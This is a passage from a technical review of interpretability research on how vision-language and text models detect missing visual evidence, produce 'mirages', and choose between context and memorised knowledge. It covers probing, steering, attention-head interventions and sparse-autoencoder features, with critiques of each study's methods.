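Suppose the user sends a photograph of the contract in which a thumb covers the payment period. The model has an image but not the evidence it needs. To notice this, it has to work out which part of the image the answer depends on and recognize that it can't see that part. Even when the number is visible, the model may ignore the photograph or let its expectation of 30 days override the 45 on the page. Researchers have trained probes for all of these problems, but the labels are harder to trust than in text because they can't check for the answer with a simple text search.

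### Videos that hide or cut off the outcome

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 matched pairs of video questions made with a physics simulator. In each pair, the "control" is answerable from the video, and the "void" has one change that makes the answer impossible to determine. In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome in the void video. In another 500, the void video stops before the end of a chaotic process, such as a die tumbling down steps, where tiny differences decide the result. The remaining 702 pairs keep the control video and change the question to an unanswerable one, such as what the color red weighs.

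Because the simulator generated the scenes, a model could have learned in training only what to expect from such scenes in general, not how a particular die landed.

The benchmark's score, the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, is

$$\mathrm{PECS} = \mathrm{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \mathrm{AbsRec} - \mathrm{FalseAbs}),$$

where Acc is the share of controls the model answers correctly, AbsRec is the share of voids on which it abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of controls on which it abstains. A model that always abstains has an accuracy of zero, and one that never abstains has a difference of zero, so both score zero.

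The standard prompt did not mention abstaining. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. It answered 63% of the controls correctly but abstained on only 49% of the voids. A second prompt added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Voids declined, standard prompt | Voids declined, with instruction | Controls declined, with instruction | PECS, standard | PECS, with instruction |
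|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 86% | 4.9% | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 38% | 66% | 2.8% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 8.9% | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 35% | 46% | 12.7% | 0.079 | 0.101 |

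With the instruction, the large models did much better and lost few correct answers, so they could often recognize missing evidence but did not act on it unless told to. The three small models in the bottom rows gained much less, and Gemma began declining a quarter of the questions it could have answered. The team probed activations only in these three models.

When models answered a void anyway, they usually described things the video did not support. In samples of about 100 such answers from each of six models, 87% to 99% contained at least one unsupported visual observation. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a video in which the wall hid all of an object's motion, and it reported that the object entered at one second, hit the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back. This resembles a mirage, except that the model was given a real video.

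Models declined the unanswerable questions about four times as often as they declined questions about videos with missing evidence. Part of this gap arises because a model can reject an unanswerable question, such as one about the weight of a color, without using the video.

### Whether the activations separate voids from controls

Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the three small models to tell voids from controls. Probes trained and tested on the same type of pair were perfect from the first layer onward. They set this result aside because a video with a wall looks different from one without, and a probe can learn to detect the wall. They relied instead on probes trained on one type of pair and tested on another. The table gives the AUROC for some of these transfers.

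| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion videos | Chaotic videos | 0.757 | 0.868 | 0.695 |
| Chaotic videos | Occlusion videos | 0.882 | 0.715 | 0.640 |
| Occlusion videos | Unanswerable questions, chaotic scenes | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.962 |
| Chaotic videos | Unanswerable questions, occlusion scenes | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.522 |
| Unanswerable questions, chaotic scenes | Unanswerable questions, occlusion scenes | 0.573 | 0.896 | 0.830 |

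The third row is the most striking. Training used the same question with different videos, while testing used the same video with different questions, so a detector for walls would not help in testing.

A probe might still succeed by predicting when the model will decline to answer. To rule this out, the team repeated the test on only the voids the model had answered and their controls. The average AUROC for each kind of transfer fell by at most 0.03 in Qwen and by up to 0.11 in Gemma. Most of the signal was therefore present even when the model's reply showed no sign of it.

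However, each figure is the best result from any layer, and the team chose that layer using the test set's labels. A probe applied to new data can score well above or below 0.5 because of some unrelated feature, and picking the best of 37 layers favors those that happen to score high. The chosen layers follow no clear pattern. In Qwen they range from the 2nd to the 36th, and Gemma's 0.909 in the third row comes from the first layer, where the model has done little of the processing needed to detect missing evidence. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the results, since seven of Qwen's twelve transfers scored above 0.8. But the scores overstate what a user with no labeled examples from a new domain would get, because that user would have to choose a layer in advance.

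### Why occlusion directions carried over

To test whether the models use this information, the team computed a steering direction for each type of pair by subtracting the average control activation from the average void activation, at layer 20 in Qwen. They added this direction while the model answered controls, to see whether it would start declining questions it could answer. The table shows how often Qwen declined under the prompt that allowed it to.

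| Direction added | Chaotic controls declined | Occlusion controls declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0% |
| From occlusion videos | 90% | 46% |
| From unanswerable questions, occlusion scenes | 100% | 48% |
| From chaotic videos | 70% | 2% |
| From unanswerable questions, chaotic scenes | 96% | 4% |

The two directions from occlusion scenes, including the one that came only from changes in the question, worked on both kinds of video. The two from chaotic scenes worked on chaotic videos but hardly at all on occlusion videos. Occlusion controls were harder to push toward refusal with any direction, so the fair comparison is within a column. In the right-hand column, the rates were 46% and 48% for the occlusion directions and 2% and 4% for the chaotic ones. These failures also show that an arbitrary push of this size does not make the model decline.

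Pramono and colleagues attribute the difference to how obvious it is that evidence is missing. A wall visibly blocks the view, so the activations may represent something general, such as "the evidence is missing". A video that stops early looks normal up to its last frame, so its direction may represent something specific to that case, such as an unfinished process. The similarities between the directions fit this account. The two video directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.05, while the occlusion direction had similarities of 0.20 and 0.25 with the two directions from unanswerable questions. The models' behavior fits too, since on the original version of the benchmark they declined 27.0% of voids with an explicit occluder, such as a tunnel, and 4.9% of the other occlusion voids.

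The way the team built the pairs suggests a simpler reason for the chaotic result. The chaotic controls show the ending and the voids do not, so subtracting one from the other also captures what endings look like, such as a die lying still. That information would be of little use for a scene with a wall.

The other two models only partly support the explanation. In Gemma, adding occlusion directions raised refusals on controls from 35% to 84%, while chaotic directions raised them from 15% to 29%. But in a later run, Gemma's chaotic video direction raised refusals only from 2% to 4% even on chaotic videos. Since that direction is weak on its own domain, its failure elsewhere needs no further explanation. In LLaVA, the two families of directions had similar effects, raising refusals from 19% to 54% and from 13% to 47%, and the directions had little in common with one another.

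Probing and steering also gave conflicting results on which signal is more general. In Qwen, the probe trained on chaotic videos scored 0.882 on occlusion videos, while the probe trained on occlusion videos scored 0.757 on chaotic ones. Yet adding the chaotic direction had almost no effect on occlusion videos. The probe results came from layer 9 and the steering results from layer 20, so the model may carry a shared signal early on that has changed or disappeared by the middle layers.

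The prompt had a large effect on steering in Qwen. Averaged over eight combinations of direction and target, adding a direction raised refusals on controls from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed declining, but only from 0% to 1% when it did not mention declining. The directions computed under the two prompts were almost identical, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.97, so the instruction seems to change how the model uses the signal more than it changes the signal itself. The effect was weaker in Gemma and absent in LLaVA.

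Pramono and colleagues conclude that these models detect that evidence is missing but fail to express it. The steering results partly support this. Subtracting the occlusion direction cut refusals on chaotic voids from 76% to 0%, so the direction affects refusals that the model makes without intervention. But adding the direction also made the model decline questions it could answer, as happened with the direction that Lavi and colleagues found for unanswerable text questions. A direction that represents a general readiness to decline would have the same effect, and the team acknowledges this possibility.

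The behavior under study was also unstable. The steering experiments used the benchmark before the team corrected or removed 46 of its 226 original occlusion pairs. In them, unsteered Qwen declined 76% of the chaotic voids when allowed to. In the later evaluation, which used different numerical precision and fewer frames, it declined 7.8%. This large gap makes it hard to tell how much the model fails to express.

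### Looking for mirages when the image is present

In the missing-evidence tests, the simulator determines whether the answer is visible. It is harder to tell whether a model used an image that does show the answer. Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe images they never received, so they may also invent what they report when an image is there. *Mirage Probes* tests whether activations can reveal this in two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

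The team labels each example by running the question with and without the image. They call the with-image reply mirage-like if both runs give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They call it non-mirage-like if the reply without the image states that the image is missing or that the question cannot be answered without it. They drop most other cases as ambiguous.

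To keep a probe from learning the topic of the question, the team had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. If the five versions produced both labels, they kept one example of each. The two examples in a pair therefore share an image and ask for the same thing. They trained four kinds of probe on these pairs:

- logistic regression on the activations of one layer or component, which is a linear probe
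- a small two-layer network on the same activations, which could find a nonlinear signal
- logistic regression on the activations of all layers joined together
- logistic regression on the difference between activations with and without the image

For the last one, the input is

$$\Delta h_{\ell,i} = h^{\mathrm{img}}_{\ell,i} - h^{\varnothing}_{\ell,i},$$

where $i$ is the example and $\ell$ the layer. The team also trained a text classifier on the words of the replies, to check whether the probes had learned anything beyond wording. The table shows accuracy on the residual stream for probes trained on the reworded pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

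| Model and benchmark | Linear | Two-layer network | All layers joined | Difference | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 72.2% | 67.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0% | 62.6% | 58.2% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 72.4% | 67.4% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
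| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 59.6% | 53.4% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 57.4% | 50.6% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

The ordinary linear probe beat the text classifier in every row, though by only 1.3 points for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the training set had just 18 examples. The paper claims this advantage holds for every component it probed, but on the outputs of Ovis's MLPs, the linear probe scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the text classifier's 66.7%. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the team reported whichever way of averaging activations over tokens did best on the test data. For attention, they reported the best result from any head or layer, which is how a linear probe on Qwen reached 81.0% on VQA-RAD.

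### What the labels and the difference probe measure

In any comparison of a model's answers with and without an image, matching answers don't show that the model ignored the image. A model might guess that an X-ray shows no fracture without seeing it, then reach the same answer by examining the bone once it has the image. The example would still count as mirage-like.

The other label doesn't depend on the with-image reply. A model that reports having no image can detect that one is missing, but it may still ignore an image when it gets one. Within a pair, the labels mostly record which wording of the question led the model to answer without an image and which led it to report that the image was missing. A probe that predicts this from with-image activations has found a real signal, but that signal doesn't necessarily mean the model is ignoring the image it was given.

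The difference probe has a more serious problem, because its input includes activations from the same no-image run that determines the label. The team fed each conversation, with the reply, back through the model and averaged the activations over tokens that included some or all of that reply. The paper does not specify which reply the no-image pass contained.

If the pass contained the reply written without the image, the probe could have read the label almost directly. For a non-mirage example, that reply states that the image is missing, which is why the example got that label. For a mirage example, the two replies are nearly the same, so subtracting one set of activations from the other would cancel most of the text's contribution. If the pass instead reused the reply written with the image, the probe could not have read the label from the wording. The activations might still show that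 the model was likely to report a missing image, which is also what the label records.

The scores put a rough limit on how much this matters. On VQA-RAD, probes that used only with-image activations reached 75.0% and 72.0%, so the no-image run accounts for the remaining 22 to 24 points. The text classifier doesn't rule the problem out, since it appears to have used only replies written with the image. A classifier given the replies written without the image should score well, because the team assigned the non-mirage label by searching those replies for particular phrases.

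The probe's uneven accuracy is evidence against a simple leak, in which it only detects the reply's admission that the image was missing. Such a probe should have worked well on all three benchmarks, but for Qwen this one reached only 79.4% on MMMU-Pro and 76.2% on MedXpertQA. Longer replies could explain the lower accuracy, since averaging over many tokens would dilute a single sentence admitting that the image was missing. Training a probe on the no-image activations alone would show how much they leak, and using the same reply in both passes would remove the most obvious source of leakage.

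The difference probe has little practical use as a detector for these labels, because anyone who can compute the difference has already run the model with and without the image and can compare the two replies. A probe saves work only if it needs only the run with the image, and probes of that kind were right 57% to 75% of the time.

### Text cues or false images

*Mirage Probes* reports that its probes worked best on VQA-RAD and, in light of this, proposes that mirages come in two kinds. The first is textual bias, where the model works out an answer from cues in the question and ignores the image. The second is a spurious image, where the model internally forms false visual content and answers as if it had seen it. If the two involve different directions in the activations, a benchmark that mixes them would be harder for a single linear probe.

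To measure how much a question gives away, they introduced the Prior Harnessing Index:

$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_{\varnothing}).$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, $Q$ is the question and $Q_{\varnothing}$ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?". A positive index means that the question's text makes the correct answer more probable. Ovis's average index was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, mirages were more common on questions with a lower index (correlation −0.36). The team infers that the text gave the model little help there, so it must have relied on imagined visual content.

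This doesn't follow, because the index tracks only the correct answer. The index is also low when a question's wording pulls the model strongly toward a wrong answer, even though that answer comes entirely from the text. A model that always answers "no" when asked about fractures would have a low index on every X-ray that shows a fracture, without imagining anything.

The team's other evidence is also indirect. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But it classified 99% of the VQA-RAD questions that did not produce mirages the same way, so the high rate reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. When the team trained separate probes on questions that needed the image and questions that did not, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. If the two groups had contained different kinds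 of mirage, training separate probes should have raised accuracy. The team replies that a model can get different information from text than a person can. That may be true, but this test still does not support the hypothesis.

VQA-RAD also differs from the other two benchmarks in that it covers a single field and includes many yes-or-no questions, which could make any signal easier to find. The paper states that the two-part account is a hypothesis and that testing it would require steering, ablation or activation patching. If the distinction held up, it would matter because rewriting benchmark questions could remove textual cues but would not stop a model from inventing images.

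### Conflicts that appear during long reasoning

When an image contradicts the text or the model's memory, the conflict may appear at only one point in a long chain of reasoning. Tang and colleagues trained a probe to find that point. For each token, the probe predicts either no conflict or a conflict between vision and memory, memory and text, or vision and text.

They collected reasoning from three vision-language models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. GPT-5 split each response into short factual claims, about 155,000 in all, and labeled each claim as supported or as showing one of the conflicts. Every token in a claim received the claim's label. Human annotators checked 10% of the annotations and agreed closely on the conflict labels (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect).

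The probes worked best in the middle to late layers, around layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 39 of 40 in the largest. The table gives the linear probe's AUROC range across the three models.

| Conflict | How the team produced it | Token by token | Best token in each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision against memory | Generated images that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand | 0.863–0.906 | 0.934–0.959 |
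| Memory against text | Common misconceptions listed in the prompt as possible answers | 0.920–0.969 | 0.984–0.986 |
| Vision against text | Photographs with a false description | 0.945–0.949 | 0.972–0.988 |

The paper's main results come from the last column. Tang and colleagues computed them by taking the boundaries of each claim from the annotations and using the highest score within them. A live monitor, which follows the reasoning as the model writes it, would not have those boundaries and has to work token by token.

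At that level, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens, including 67.1% of those where vision conflicted with memory, and wrongly flagged 11.3% of other tokens. Conflict tokens made up about 4% to 7% of the reasoning. At 5%, about four in five flagged tokens would be false alarms. A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged tokens in a row, but it would react later.

When the probe detected a conflict, it identified the right kind 99.4% of the time for memory against text, 94.8% for vision against text and 80.7% for vision against memory. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent the three conflicts differently. However, each kind of conflict came from its own dataset and style of prompt. Every memory-against-text prompt listed wrong answers and asked whether they were the reason, and every vision-against-memory prompt required a four-step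 analysis. A probe that recognized the prompt format would identify the conflict just as well. Ruling this out would require testing all three conflicts in the same format, along with matching prompts that contain no conflict.

Prompt format can't so easily explain how the probe separates conflict from no conflict, because both kinds of token occur in the same response. But the labels are open to question. In one example, a model was given a picture that included blue apples and correctly listed blue among the colors of the fruit. It then wrote that the apples were red and concluded that there were no blue apples. The probe marked 48 tokens as conflicts between vision and memory and only 2 as conflicts between vision and text. This looks like prior override, since the model mentioned the color and then failed to assign it to an apple.

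In many other cases, a false claim about an image could just as well come from the model misperceiving the image. GPT-5 had to judge from the written response whether the model had relied on memory, and misperception can produce the same response. The probe may therefore detect false claims whatever their cause. Asking each model about the same detail separately, as in the tests of speech models, would help distinguish the two causes.

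Tang and colleagues also tried to reduce conflicts while the models were writing. One method added a direction computed from conflict and no-conflict tokens. In the model R1-Onevision, it lowered vision-against-text conflict from 10% to 7% of tokens but raised memory-against-text conflict from 15% to 20%. The other method used the probe to choose among the five most likely next tokens, favoring those that seemed least likely to lead to a conflict. This cut R1-Onevision's vision-against-text rate from 10% to 2%, but the rate in the largest model stayed at 3%.

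The same probe that guided the choice of tokens also measured these rates, so a fall could mean only that the vision-language model had switched to wording the probe did not flag. In a separate, more convincing evaluation, a language model checked the claims in the responses against the image, the text or known facts. Using the probe to guide the vision-language model toward the more reliable source reduced obvious errors by about 30%. Pushing it toward the other source mostly failed or made the responses worse.

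The reliable source depended on the benchmark. When memory and text disagreed, the text was always a misconception, so the method succeeded by shifting answers toward memory. A user with an unusual contract needs the opposite, with the model answering from the figure on the page rather than from memory. These results give little reason to think the same method would achieve that.

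## Interventions on text models that choose between context and memory

Probes can detect signals of a conflict or of an answer's source, but they don't show whether the model uses those signals. Interventions can test that. Suppose we tell a model that the capital of France is Rome and then ask it for the capital of France. The context supports "Rome", but the model's memory supports "Paris". If switching off one attention head changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that head influenced the choice.

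### How the two answers reach the end of the prompt

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, processes prompts like this one. In one experiment, they zeroed the output of the attention blocks or the MLPs in a few neighboring layers. In another, they stopped the last position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to particular words.

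The early MLPs mattered most for processing the words of the prompt, including "France". The last position then received information about the question, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("France"). In the middle and late layers, it received the competing answers from the opening sentence. Attention to "Rome" brought in the context's answer, while attention to "France" brought in what the model had learned about the country. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the opening sentence made it less likely.

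However, an answer that matches the model's memory may not come from memory. When the team added a sentence giving the correct capital, GPT-2 XL chose that capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention showed that the model now mostly copied "Paris" from the added sentence and no longer drew it from "France".

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had already looked for individual heads behind each answer. Each head $h$ adds a vector $o_h$ to the residual stream at the last position. The model scores a possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with a vector $w$ for that token, so a head's direct contribution to the contest is

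$$\Delta_h = \langle o_h, w_{\text{Rome}}\rangle - \langle o_h, w_{\text{Paris}}\rangle.$$

Yu and colleagues named heads that consistently favored the context's answer "in-context heads" and those that favored the learned answer "memory heads".

They tested the heads on 62,992 prompts that paired countries with false capitals. In Pythia-1.4B, they multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7. Answers from the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and answers from memory fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memory answers only to 50%.

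Multiplying by a negative number makes the head work against the capital it would normally promote, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head. The 86.2% therefore measures how much the head can influence the answer, which may be much more than it ordinarily does. The head was also specialized for geography. On a broader set of facts, the same intervention reduced both answers from context and answers from memory, and produced more answers that matched neither.

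Jin and colleagues used path patching to isolate each head's effect. They ran the original prompt and a second version with the false capital replaced by a meaningless token. They then reran the original with every head's output held fixed, except for one head whose output came from the second version. The score for that head is

$$S_h = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})) - (\tilde P_h(\text{Rome}) - \tilde P_h(\text{Paris}))\big],$$

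where $\tilde P_h$ is the probability after the swap. A high score means that the head favors the context.

The team could shift models toward either source by switching off the heads that favored the other. On average across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share based on context from 50.3% to 88.8%. The team had found the heads using only facts about capital cities. Removing them also shifted answers about other facts, but unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised memory answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for a dataset about countries. The team did not test how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities.

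*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that the two heads in GPT-2 small that most favored the true answer worked mainly by suppressing the false one, not by retrieving the learned fact as the name "memory head" suggests. Given a prompt that "redefined" the iPhone as a Google product, these heads attended to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

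McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already studied one of the two GPT-2 heads in *Copy Suppression*. They found that across ordinary text, this head lowers the score of a word that appears in the context and that earlier layers already predict. This behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. The head corrects for excessive copying, and it helps a true answer only if something else in the model promotes that answer.

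*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a replication by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), shows the difference. They reworded the prompts as questions and kept the 4,329 on which GPT-2 small gave either the true or the false answer. Strengthening the two heads cut false answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the other 1,403 prompts, the model now gave an answer that matched neither. Answers with no identified source therefore account for most of the net drop in false answers, although GPT-2 small could answer every one of these questions correctly without the false statement.

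The replication also found that many prompts contained the true answer. Two categories, vehicles and computing, made up more than half of the original GPT-2 dataset, and their questions were mostly about who made products such as "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can answer "Microsoft" by copying it from the product's name, so the experiment partly tested which of two words in the prompt the model would copy. In most other categories, the false answer still won more often after the intervention.

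The method also found no similarly powerful heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger model. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the larger model uses more heads to choose between context and memory, or the method misses the important ones. It measures only a head's direct effect on the final scores, so it would miss a head that works by changing what later layers do.

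It is also unclear whether a head that copies "Rome" is following the false claim or just repeating a city from the prompt. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) separates the two by adding a fact that is true but irrelevant. A prompt might include the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan before asking for the capital of China. A model that answers "Tokyo" is repeating a city rather than following a claim about China's capital, since the prompt contains no such claim. Switching off heads on these prompts therefore tests their role in repetition when context and memory don't conflict.

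### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, challenged the idea that each attention head always favors either context or memory. Earlier studies had mostly given models a single sentence with a wrong name substituted in. Li and colleagues also gave the models a coherent passage that supported the false answer with invented evidence.

They switched off one attention head at a time in a small Gemma model and measured how each answer's probability changed. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer after a bare substitution.

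| Head removed | Context answer, substitution | Context answer, coherent passage | Memory answer, substitution | Memory answer, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Half of the leading heads reversed their effect. Li and colleagues describe this as context heads becoming memory heads, but Jin and colleagues' definition would reverse the labels, since removing a memory head should help the context. Under either naming, the last two heads favored one source when the prompt contained a single false sentence and the other source when it contained a full passage. A head's role therefore depends on what earlier layers pass to it, and a list of memory heads found with one kind of prompt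 may be wrong for another.

Interventions also interfered with each other. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose individual removal helped the memory answer, then removed several at once on coherent passages. The target answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with the top head removed and to 0.24 with the top three, but fell back to 0.14 with the top ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently than they did in individual tests.

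Their method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), addresses each problem separately. It first scores every head on four examples that cover different kinds of conflict, and keeps only heads whose effect is never in the wrong direction. For each new prompt, it records the chosen heads' outputs during an unmodified first run, then adds a scaled copy of them at the same places during a second run. Because the added vectors come from the unmodified run, changes to early heads can't alter them.

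JuICE beat earlier methods in most comparisons across 11 datasets and six models, and could get a model to give its learned answer even when the context was a coherent false passage. But it is reliable because it leaves out the heads that favor context in some cases and memory in others, so its success doesn't explain how the model ordinarily uses those heads.

Heads chosen this way may affect which of two competing answers a model gives, wherever the answers come from. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applied the same method to cases where a model had learned two conflicting answers in training and neither was in the context. On one dataset, SynWikiBio, the method's success rate ranged from 83.9% to 99.4% depending on the model.

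### What tips the balance

Even without an intervention, the choice of model and the prompt also affect whether the answer comes from context or memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioral experiments on 31 models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact.

Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memory use. Seventeen of the 31 models also answered from memory more often for frequently mentioned countries, but this effect disappeared in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Further training after basic text prediction had no consistent effect. It raised memory use by an average of 20.9 percentage points in the instruction-trained Ministral 3 models and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

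The wording of the question could outweigh all of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the learned capital when a standard question followed the false statement. When the same false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model gave the learned capital 95.0% of the time. A model's apparent preference for its context may therefore hold only for the template tested, and the same may be true of attention heads found with that template.

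A coherent passage supporting the false answer made all 31 models follow the context more often, by a median of 19 points. Unrelated text had less predictable effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but the same text lowered them by as much as 38.8 points in other model families. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which an unrelated passage made six models abandon a learned answer in more than 60% of cases. The passage didn't contradict the learned answer, so a model that abandons a learned answer hasn't always adopted one from another source.

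Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text and limited answers to ten tokens. This keeps the comparison fair, but readers can infer little from the results about how chat or reasoning models behave in normal use.

### A knob for following the context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single place in the model that controls whether it follows the context or its memory. Each prompt contained a false statement, a question and an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. A model passed an example only if it gave the context's answer under the first instruction and the answer from memory under the second. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 examples, after which it did the task well enough for them to study its method.

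They then ran the same statement and question with each instruction and copied attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. The answers appeared in later layers. When the team switched the model toward the context, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers seem to determine which source the model uses, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from that source.

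Next, they looked for a single direction that carries this decision at layer 16. Let $h_t$ be the residual stream at the last position in the run they want to change, $h_s$ the same vector in the run with the opposite instruction, and $u$ a direction of length one. The intervention replaces only the part of $h_t$ that lies along $u$:

$$\tilde h_t = (I - uu^\top)h_t + uu^\top h_s.$$

The team kept the model fixed and adjusted $u$ until this swap made the model answer as if it had received the other instruction. Once they had found the direction, they no longer needed the second run. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along $u$ by hand:

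$$\tilde h = (I - uu^\top)h + c\,u,$$

with $c = 6$ for the context and $c = -6$ for memory.

With the knob alone, the trained model answered correctly both from context and from memory on 83% of examples, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction also worked in the version of Llama without the extra training, which reached 73% with no examples in its prompt, far better than it did with written instructions. So the training probably taught the model to use a direction that already existed. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, did well with ten worked examples in its prompt but scored 0% without them.

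Minder and colleagues found directions with the same function in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, the models that did better at the task also had more widely separated values along $u$ for the two instructions (correlation of 0.908).

This is better evidence than an ordinary steering result. The first intervention uses values that the model produced, and adjusting the value along $u$ can move the answer toward either context or memory, which scaling a single head did not do well. But the two runs in each pair differ only in their instructions, so $u$ captures how the model responds to being told which source to use. Setting the value by hand also controls the answer when there is no instruction, but this does not establish whether the model normally uses this direction to settle a conflict without an instruction. Minder and colleagues also leave open whether the direction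 affects other kinds of instruction-following. The models followed the context more reliably when they could copy the answer than when they had to use a changed fact in a calculation.

### Sparse features and entropy neurons

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, started from choices that the models made without being told which source to trust. They sorted conflicts by whether the model had answered from the context or from memory. Using a sparse autoencoder, they then selected the features whose activity was most informative about that choice, measured by mutual information. Their method, SpARE, removes features associated with the unwanted source and adds those associated with the wanted one. To steer toward memory, it computes

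$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i, 0),$$

$$h' = h + \alpha\big(g(z^+) - g(z^-)\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is the current activity of feature $i$, and $z_{C,i}$ and $z_{M,i}$ are its typical values for context and memory answers. Each typical value is set to zero if the feature is not linked to that source. The function $g$ turns features back into an activation vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The limits in the first line keep the method from removing more of a feature than is present or adding more than is typical.

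The table shows how often the models gave the intended answer on NQSwap, a set of questions with altered passages.

| Model | Memory answers, before | Memory answers, steered to memory | Context answers, before | Context answers, steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |

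SpARE could steer the models toward either context or memory, but even when steered toward memory, they gave the memorized answer less than half the time. For Llama 3, worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well as SpARE, at 43.7% for memory and 73.4% for context. SpARE worked best in the middle layers, as the knob did.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the features for one source and added none, the models never gave the context's answer or the memorized one. Adding features without removing any did worse than no intervention. If the features only determined which source the models used, removing those for one source should have made the models favor the other. The edit may have damaged the computation, but in that case the features do more than choose a source.

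Steering Llama 3 toward memory also made a conflict probe worse at recognizing passages that contradicted the model's memory, while steering it toward the context made the probe better at this. The passages were the same throughout, so the probe's signal depends partly on which source the model is about to follow.

Entropy neurons are MLP neurons that change how spread out the next-token probabilities are but barely affect the order of the candidates. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons in the last layer suppress copying from the context. They fixed these neurons at their average activity and compared the effect with that of fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The prompts repeated a false sentence, as in their earlier probing study.

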